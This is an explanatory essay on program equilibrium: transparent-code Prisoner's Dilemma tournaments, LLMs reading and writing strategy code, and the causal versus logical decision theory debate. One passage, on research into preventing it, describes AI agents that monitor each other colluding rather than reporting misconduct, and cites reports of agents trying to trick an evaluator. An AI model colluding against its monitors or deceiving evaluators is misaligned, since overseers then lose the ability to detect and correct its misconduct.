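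The entrants had access to much of the theory. Before the deadline, forum members discussed FairBot and PrudentBot, and one of them posted a program that usually ran its opponent and copied the result but occasionally cooperated without running it. This was ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld's paper presented several years later. But *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80 percent of the time and scored 39. The next two cooperated or defected with equal probability and scored 38 and 36.

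### How much of it was luck?

Chance had a large effect on the ranking because there were so many random programs and only one match per pair. Three entrants submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. Another forum member ran the whole tournament 100 more times and averaged the scores. The table shows some of the results.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
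|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected in every match of the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80 percent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponents | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot (three entries) | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

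In the reruns, randomness no longer had an advantage on average, but neither did cooperation. The average score was 29.5, compared with 40 if every program had cooperated and 20 if every program had defected.

Quinn's program exploited other entrants' tests and the contest's time limit. The sample entry in the rules cooperated with any program that cooperated with CooperateBot, as TitForTatBot does, and some entrants submitted programs with similar tests. Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots, so it could pass such a test and then defect, earning 3 units. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds before defecting, so a program that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 instead of 1. Quinn explained that he added the delay to lower rivals' scores, since programs that simulated his that carefully would defect against it anyway.

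The second program in the reruns was a failed attempt at cooperation. Its author, selbram, meant it to check that its opponents could reproduce their own text properly and then copy them. Selbram had expected many more programs of the same kind. In practice, the check made the program a DefectBot. Another entrant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with it would have cooperated with a real DefectBot.

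### Why defection did well

In this tournament, a program that always defects gets 20 units, plus 2 for every opponent that cooperates. If selbram's program kept defecting in the reruns, its average of 36.15 means about 8 of its 20 opponents cooperated.

A program that copies its opponents' moves gets 20 units, plus only 1 for every opponent that cooperates with it. This is roughly what ε-grounded FairBot gets when ε is small. To match selbram's score, it would have needed cooperation from about 16 of the 20 other programs, which was impossible in a field with so many random players and defectors. (Oesterheld wrote a version of ε-grounded FairBot in 2018 for a test in a transparent tournament. It is in the same family of languages as the 2013 entries and gets its own text by quining.)

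The result is therefore consistent with the theory of program equilibrium. Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot are an equilibrium, but that doesn't make the program a good choice against three CooperateBots and several coin-tossers.

Several entrants also had trouble writing what they intended. One submitted a variant of PrudentBot that tested opponents by simulating them, but it crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code, and scored 25. The entrant who placed last noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but left it unchanged. According to one forum member, the people who worked hardest on their programs had planned for sophisticated opponents but met mostly simple ones.

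### What the prize rewarded

A prize of half a bitcoin for first place gives entrants a different goal from maximizing expected utility. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld describes two ways prizes for rank distort such contests. They reward risk, because a program with a small chance of coming first can be worth more than one that reliably comes tenth. They also reward spite, because lowering a rival's score can improve a program's own rank.

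Sy's program illustrates the first problem, since it won with a score four units above its long-run average. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt each other at little loss to themselves. Quinn's nine-second delay suggests that entrants can still find such a way in the rules for running the programs, if not in the payoff table.

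Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it can't improve its rank by hurting an opponent. But each program then meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its quality.

### A tournament that cooperators won

In 2014 another LessWrong member held a tournament in which eleven programs played 100 rounds against each opponent and could run each other before making a move. The organizer repeated the contest 1,000 times, eliminating low scorers in stages during each run. DefectBot never survived the first stage. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout it.

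The three finalists used similar strategies. They simulated the opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and otherwise defected. This let them cooperate with each other while exploiting programs that didn't retaliate.

Running the opponent also helped with a problem that Howard had pointed out, that cooperation unravels when both players know which round is the last. One entrant described a simple solution:

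1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then. If it would defect in either, defect now.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

With the two-for-one payoffs, a program written to defect only in round 100 would get 7 units from the last three rounds if its opponent kept cooperating, instead of the 6 it would get by cooperating to the end. Against this rule it gets at most 3, less than if it had been written to cooperate throughout, because the punishment starts in round 98, before the defection.

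Reading programs explains only part of this success. Tit for tat and similar strategies can sustain cooperation over many rounds without seeing any code, and simulation mainly added protection against defection in the final rounds. The 2013 tournament was the harder test because it had only one round.

### Populations of programs with known outcomes

In 2013, programming errors and time limits made it hard to tell whether the ideas or the code had failed. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a tournament's results from outcomes they had already proved, with the proofs checked in Lean. They use the eight programs from their partial-information experiment, but now every program identifies its opponent with certainty.

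The researchers want to prevent cooperation. Developers may assign AI agents to check each other's work and report misconduct. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation is collusion. The researchers mention reports from 2026 that OpenAI agents trying to trick an evaluator had ended their own runs to get information for others, which looked irrational for each agent. These reports motivate the researchers' question but don't test program equilibrium.

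The payoffs are again 3, 2, 0 and −1, so a defector destroys three units to gain one. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates with everyone else and gets 2, and a DefectBot arrives. If a fraction x of the population would cooperate with it, it expects

3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x

This is at most 2 as long as x is at most 2/3, so only a third of the population needs to defect against DefectBot. In the two-for-one game, half the population must do so.

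The game between these eight programs has infinitely many equilibria, because players can choose between programs at random with different probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the *extreme* equilibria, the corner points from which the others can be built by averaging. There are 21, in three groups:

- In one group, the players always cooperate.
- In another, they mix programs in a way that produces cooperation with probability 11/18, or about 61 percent.
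- In the third, they always defect.

FairBot has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The third that defects against DefectBot can also include other programs, such as TitForTatBot.

To see which of the equilibria a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolving populations, as in their other experiment, using a standard model called *replicator dynamics*. Every simulated population converged to cooperation, even though full defection is also an equilibrium.

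The result held up fairly well under different assumptions. The rate of convergence to cooperation was 97.5 percent with ten programs instead of eight, and 95.9 percent when the researchers assumed that the proof searches they couldn't settle would succeed instead of fail.

All of these results depend on the choice of programs. Replicator dynamics can spread or eliminate a program but can't create one, so a strategy missing from the list can never invade. FairBot's minimum share of 1/9 is also specific to this list and these payoffs, and adding two programs was enough to end the perfect record of convergence. In the 2013 tournament, by contrast, a time-wasting program that no theorist had analyzed had the highest average score.

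### Language models as readers of code

Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can now work out what a program will do, as people and proofs can, and they read and write code well enough to take part in program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well the models read code, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing software library. A model had to predict from each strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

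To make sure the models weren't relying on helpful names and comments, the researchers also tested them on two altered versions of the code. The table gives accuracy for six of the twelve models. The first two reason step by step by design, and the last four were told to.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
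| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The other six were GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Small and two larger Qwen 2.5 models. Step-by-step reasoning made some of them much more accurate. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 percent. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. All twelve models are more than a year old, so these figures are probably a poor guide to current models' abilities.

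An accuracy of 84 percent would be enough to support cooperation in the two-for-one game. Suppose Alice's program uses a model to classify Bob's program as cooperative or not, and the model is right 84 percent of the time in both cases. By the same calculation as for a similarity signal, Bob expects 1.84 units if he submits the same program as Alice and 1.32 if he submits DefectBot. Any accuracy above two-thirds would make defecting unprofitable.

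But the benchmark is easier than the program game. The strategies in it don't read their opponents' code, so a model never has to predict a program that is predicting it. The opponent is always the simplest one possible. And nobody wrote the strategies to mislead a reader, whereas Bob can search for a defecting program that Alice's model misjudges. Accuracy on ordinary code is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on code designed to look cooperative.

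### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all based on Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and the programs could read each other's current code during it. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and how it had played, and could rewrite its own. Each pairing played ten matches, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

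They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colors. In the Coin Game's usual form, a player gains one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two, which is the same two-for-one exchange as before.

Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. These instructions clearly affected the code. Agents in the honest group relied heavily on defenses against exploitation and were the main users of direct imitation. Those in the deceptive group attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game.

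This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reading code caused the cooperation. An agent that defects in one round can face retaliation in the next round or the next match, and tit for tat appears often in the training text of language models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents that were transparent to each other and trained by trial and error did not settle on cooperative equilibria. Separating the effect of reading code from that of repeated play would require single-round matches between agents that never meet again.

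The researchers also let populations of agents with the three kinds of instructions evolve, and report that the populations converge to approximate program equilibria. The word "approximate" matters because in a true program equilibrium no player could earn more by switching to any other program, and an evolving population tests only the programs that its models happen to write.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to search for good responses more systematically. The method holds one player's code fixed and asks a model to write a response. It then runs the response, gives the model written feedback on the payoffs and programming errors, and asks for an improved version. The players can then swap roles. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents on a grid must cooperate to collect food.

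Success in coordination games doesn't carry over easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players in a coordination game do well by matching each other, and once they match, neither gains by changing. In the two-for-one game, a search for best responses can lead away from cooperation. CooperateBot does as well against FairBot as another FairBot does, so the search may select it, and the best response to CooperateBot is to defect.

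### Has any program found a Löbian proof during a match?

No two programs in these tests found a proof of mutual cooperation while they played. The 2013 entrants mostly simulated their opponents, searched their code for telltale words, or ignored them. One forum member had warned beforehand that a proof-based entry would need a theorem prover able to prove things about itself and about the other program's prover, all within ten seconds. Duclaux and colleagues proved in advance what their programs would do and then looked up the results. Language models judge what code will do, and their judgments, unlike sound proofs, can be wrong.

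The closest thing in 2013 was software by Barasz and one of his co-authors that calculates the result of a match between modal agents, which are idealized. It doesn't give a program a way to analyze whatever code an opponent submits.

One commenter on Mennen's results proposed a way to avoid the search. Entrants would submit their programs with proofs of claims about the programs' behavior, and the tournament software would check the proofs. A program would then only have to read its opponent's verified claims. The commenter suggested a claim like "I cooperate with anyone who verifiably makes this same claim," but noted that entrants would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand. Two entrants who expressed the same idea in different words would defect against each other, just as two CliqueBots do when one contains an extra comment.

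## Do these results refute the argument for defection?

Critch thinks these results count against the reasoning behind the argument for defection. He argues this with an example of two FairBots that run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Alice's program has found its proof and is about to print C. What Bob's program prints can't affect what Alice's prints, so Bob's program seems to have a reason to print D. Alice's would still print C, and Bob would get 3 instead of 2.

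This is the dominance argument again, applied to the last instant before the programs print. Critch answers that nobody can get those 3 units. If FairBot's proofs are sound, no program can print D while FairBot prints C. A program that switched to D at the last moment would have different source code. Alice's program would read that code, find no proof that it prints C, and print D, leaving Bob with 1 unit.

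Critch concludes that classical game theory, and causal decision theory more generally, are inadequate for describing programs that reason about each other's code.

### Causal reasoning and Newcomb's problem

In causal decision theory, which Critch credits to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you judge an action only by what it would cause. Let a be the probability that the other player would cooperate if you cooperated, and b the probability that they would cooperate if you defected. Cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 1 + 2b. Evidential decision theory uses the same formulas, but a and b are the probabilities that the other player cooperates given that you cooperate and given that you defect.

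The two theories disagree about the FairBots. On the causal reading, a and b are both 1, because Alice's program is about to print C whatever Bob's program prints, so printing D is worth 3 and printing C is worth 2. On the evidential reading, a is 1 and b is 0, because a FairBot never prints C against a program that prints D, so printing C is worth 2 and printing D is worth 1.

As Critch points out, Newcomb's problem divides the theories in the same way, with Alice's program in the role of the predictor. Alice's program can predict the choice because it has read the chooser's source code, whereas Newcomb's problem gives no explanation for the predictor's reliability.

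Howard had already described a version without proofs. Some programs run on fast computers and others on slow ones, and a fast program always has time to work out what a slow one will do. The fast program then makes the same move, a strategy Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT, so the slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Howard says the slow program faces Newcomb's problem, and he explains how to handle it from the programmer's point of view.

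The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments by Hurley and Bermúdez that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ significantly. One difference in Critch's example is that both programs make predictions, while Newcomb's problem has one predictor and one chooser.

### Does it matter that 3 is out of reach?

Critch is right that no program can get 3 from FairBot, but this doesn't fully answer the dominance argument, because every match has only one possible outcome once we fix both programs. CooperateBot can't print D against DefectBot, so a payoff of 1 is logically impossible for it. If impossibility justifies FairBot in passing up 3 units, it also justifies CooperateBot in passing up 1, yet nobody would defend CooperateBot's payoff of 0 that way.

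FairBot differs from CooperateBot in that *no* opponent can get 3 from it. This gives Bob a good reason not to submit a defecting program. But the reason comes from comparing the programs Bob could submit, not the letters that one program could print. A defender of the classical analysis can accept this reason, because Alice and Bob make the same comparison in the program game.

The causal theorist's claim about the screens is also true as stated. Suppose a hardware fault changes Bob's letter to D after his program has finished. Alice's screen still shows C, and if the payoffs depend on the screens, Bob gets 3. But Bob can exploit this only if he arranges the fault in advance, which would make it part of his strategy. Alice's program will defect if it can detect the arrangement. Otherwise, Bob can deviate undetected, and mutual cooperation was never an equilibrium.

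### The classical answer

Tennenholtz treats the programmers as the players in the program game, and they are the ones who would be irrational to deviate. Ordinary Nash reasoning is enough to explain why Bob submits a program that provably cooperates with Alice's FairBot, because no other program would earn him more than 1.

Bob should make the same choice under causal decision theory, because Alice's program reads his, so his choice of program affects what hers outputs. If he is choosing between FairBot and DefectBot, a is 1 and b is 0 through ordinary cause and effect. Under this theory, he should choose D only when he is choosing which letter his program prints and Alice's program has already read the code.

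Critch says that his programs outperform classical Nash equilibria. They do better than the equilibrium of the two-action game, but they form an equilibrium of the program game. The dominance argument also still holds, because D yields one unit more than C whenever the other player's action stays fixed, as it does against CooperateBot and DefectBot.

Some game theorists think it was a mistake to look for cooperation in the original game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics including Binmore argue that any problem of cooperation posed by the Prisoner's Dilemma is unsolvable, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. A better model of cooperation may be the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares separately.

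If Alice and Bob can submit only FairBot or DefectBot, their game looks much like a stag hunt:

| | Bob: FairBot | Bob: DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Choosing between FairBot and DefectBot is an unusually safe stag hunt. A hunter who waits for the stag alone normally goes hungry, but FairBot gets 1 against DefectBot, the same payoff another DefectBot would get. The programs solve the problem by giving the players new moves, which supports the critics' claim that the original moves offered no solution.

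### Who is choosing?

Kalai and colleagues treat programs as one kind of commitment device. The idea that a player can gain by committing goes back to Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. If Alice hires an agent and gives the agent an irreversible instruction to play a certain strategy, she has committed herself to it.

An unconditional instruction to cooperate wouldn't help her, because Bob would then do best by defecting, and she would get 0. She needs a conditional commitment, like a legal contract that binds each party only if the other is bound too.

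On this reading, the two rooms are not paradoxical. A buyer who has already received the goods would gain by not paying, but the seller might not have delivered them without a binding promise of payment. Similarly, Bob gave up the option of printing D when he submitted FairBot, and doing so secured Alice's cooperation.

That explains Bob's choice, but it is less clear whether it is rational for his program to print C. FairBot follows a fixed rule, so asking this may be like asking whether a contract is rational. Suppose Bob instead submits a program that uses causal decision theory to choose between the two letters just before it prints. It will print D. Alice's FairBot can determine this from the code, so it defects, and Bob gets 1, which is less than he would have got by submitting FairBot, which can't depart from its rule at the last moment.

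The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly asks why anyone should expect a person whose intentions are visible to carry out an intention to cooperate when they would gain by ignoring it. It says conditional strategies are more convincing when the task is to design a player, an approach it associates with the philosopher Peter Danielson. It suggests that transparent players may be better off if they can bind themselves to irrevocable "action protocols" than if they always act on the intentions they form at the time.

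It may not always be rational to follow a rule, even if the rule is worth adopting. Gauthier recommended a rule called constrained maximization, which is to cooperate with players who would cooperate if you did, and to defect against others. He once held that it is rational to act on any disposition that it is rational to acquire.

Parfit (2001) tests this principle in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One always carries out his threats, and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way he can stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's principle, it is rational for the second man to refuse and die. Parfit says that Gauthier once accepted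 this conclusion but later revised his view.

FairBot's rule is easier to defend because it never leads to disaster. If its proofs are sound, FairBot gets 2 whenever it cooperates. Even on the causal theorist's account, it gives up only one unit by following the rule. But Parfit's example shows that a good policy can require a bad act, so showing that FairBot is a good program to submit isn't enough to show that printing C is itself rational.

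### Binmore's position

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore proposed that players exchange Gödel numbers, which Howard pictures written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore still rejected cooperation as irrational. He also wanted rational players to be able to exploit bad play. In a passage Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares players who can't do this to the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too.

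PrudentBot meets this standard, since it exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with its own copies. So we can accept Binmore's view of good play without accepting his conclusion about cooperation. His conclusion would follow if the players only learned each other's moves by exchanging Gödel numbers, because C is never the better reply to a known move. Reading code can support cooperation only because the other player's move may then depend on one's own code.

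Binmore also objects to a similar argument about people. In a 2006 work, he says that game theorists reject the idea that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions through facial expressions or in other ways, and call it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He finds the idea in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason*, and says that Darwin considered it at length and rejected it.

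This objection is about what people can detect in each other, so it doesn't affect the theorems about programs. It is also compatible with the weaker claim that people sometimes reveal their intentions without meaning to. In the two-for-one game, cooperating can be the better choice even when responsiveness is only a little above 1/2.

### Is this still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Another objection is that the program game requires someone to guarantee that the code each program reads is the code its opponent runs, and the prisoners have no such guarantee. Without it, Bob could show Alice's program FairBot's code but run DefectBot.

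The guarantee has to cover the moves as well as the code. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the strategies they choose, but he assumes that the players play those strategies. If Bob could see his program's output and then play something else, he would again be choosing between C and D.

The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an inspection exposes a false text with probability t, and Alice's program then defects. If Bob shows FairBot's text and defects, he expects

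3(1 − t) + t = 3 − 2t

Bob gets 2 by being honest, so he gains nothing by cheating if t is at least 1/2. This is again the threshold for responsiveness, because t is how much Bob's cheating raises the chance that Alice's program defects.

Exchanging source code leaves the payoffs of all four outcomes unchanged, unlike having a court fine defectors. But it does change what the players can do, so a result about the program game can't contradict a theorem about the game in which players choose only C or D.

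The online debate *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how easily people can confuse the two games. Isaac argues that all rational agents will make the same choice, so they should cooperate. His critic, Steve, imagines a copy of Isaac's ideal agent, changed only to defect against the original. When the two play each other, Steve's agent gets 3 and Isaac's gets 0.

Isaac replies that Steve's agent is irrational because its defection causes his own agent to defect. Steve asks how, and it turns out that Isaac has been assuming the agents can read each other's source code.

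Steve points out that Isaac has treated two different reasons to cooperate as one. The players may be similar, as in the argument from superrationality, or they may be able to read each other's code. His special case shows that similarity can be a weak reason, because a single line can turn a near-perfect copy into a defector, whereas an agent that reads the code can find that line.

Isaac also thought the standard game already gave the players this access, because textbooks describe it as a game of complete information. Steve and others reply that the term means only that players know the rules and everyone's payoffs. Chess is a game of complete information, for example, even though the players don't know each other's plans.

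The value of studying the program game depends on how well it fits real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but that we can often predict each other. Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate publicly before they act. The assumption that players know nothing about each other's reasoning is also an idealization, and the program game may be a closer model of some real conflicts.

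### What the two sides disagree about

Critch and a defender of the classical analysis can agree on all the theorems, and that the dominance argument holds whenever the other player's action stays fixed, but they disagree about what the player is choosing.

| What the player chooses | Payoff for cooperating with FairBot | Payoff for defecting against FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| The letter on the screen, with the other letter fixed at C | 2 | 3 |
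| The program to submit | 2, if FairBot can prove the cooperation | 1 |
| What the program's text outputs, wherever anyone computes it or proves it | 2 | 1 |

The third row is the best way to understand Critch's claim that a FairBot can't treat its decision as independent of its opponent's. The output of a given program text is a mathematical fact, which Bob's program establishes by running and Alice's establishes by finding a proof. If deciding means settling what the text outputs, then deciding also settles what Alice's program can prove. On this view, which some of its supporters call logical decision theory, C is the right choice even at the moment of printing.

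It is hard to say what would have happened if the program had printed D, because its text outputs C. The question is like asking what else would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 40. Causal decision theory avoids this problem because the hypothetical change is to the screen or to the submitted program, and both changes are physical events. A theory in which the output of a fixed text changes has to include an explanation of which other mathematical facts change with it, and the theorems about FairBot don't provide one.

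Barasz and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than Critch. They ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They say their setup is artificial, most obviously because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability. Even the versions with limits on proof length might need impractically long computations.

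They don't think the results have direct implications for people, because people's ability to read each other only slightly resembles the model. Governments and corporations may be closer, but applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward either. Kalai and colleagues similarly warn that their own devices are mathematical constructions and may not be "natural" in real life.

Barasz and colleagues claim their theorems show that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, though not yet practical. A defender of the classical analysis doesn't have to accept even that, because an ordinary causal reasoner who expected to face FairBot, and had to choose a program to submit, could also submit FairBot.
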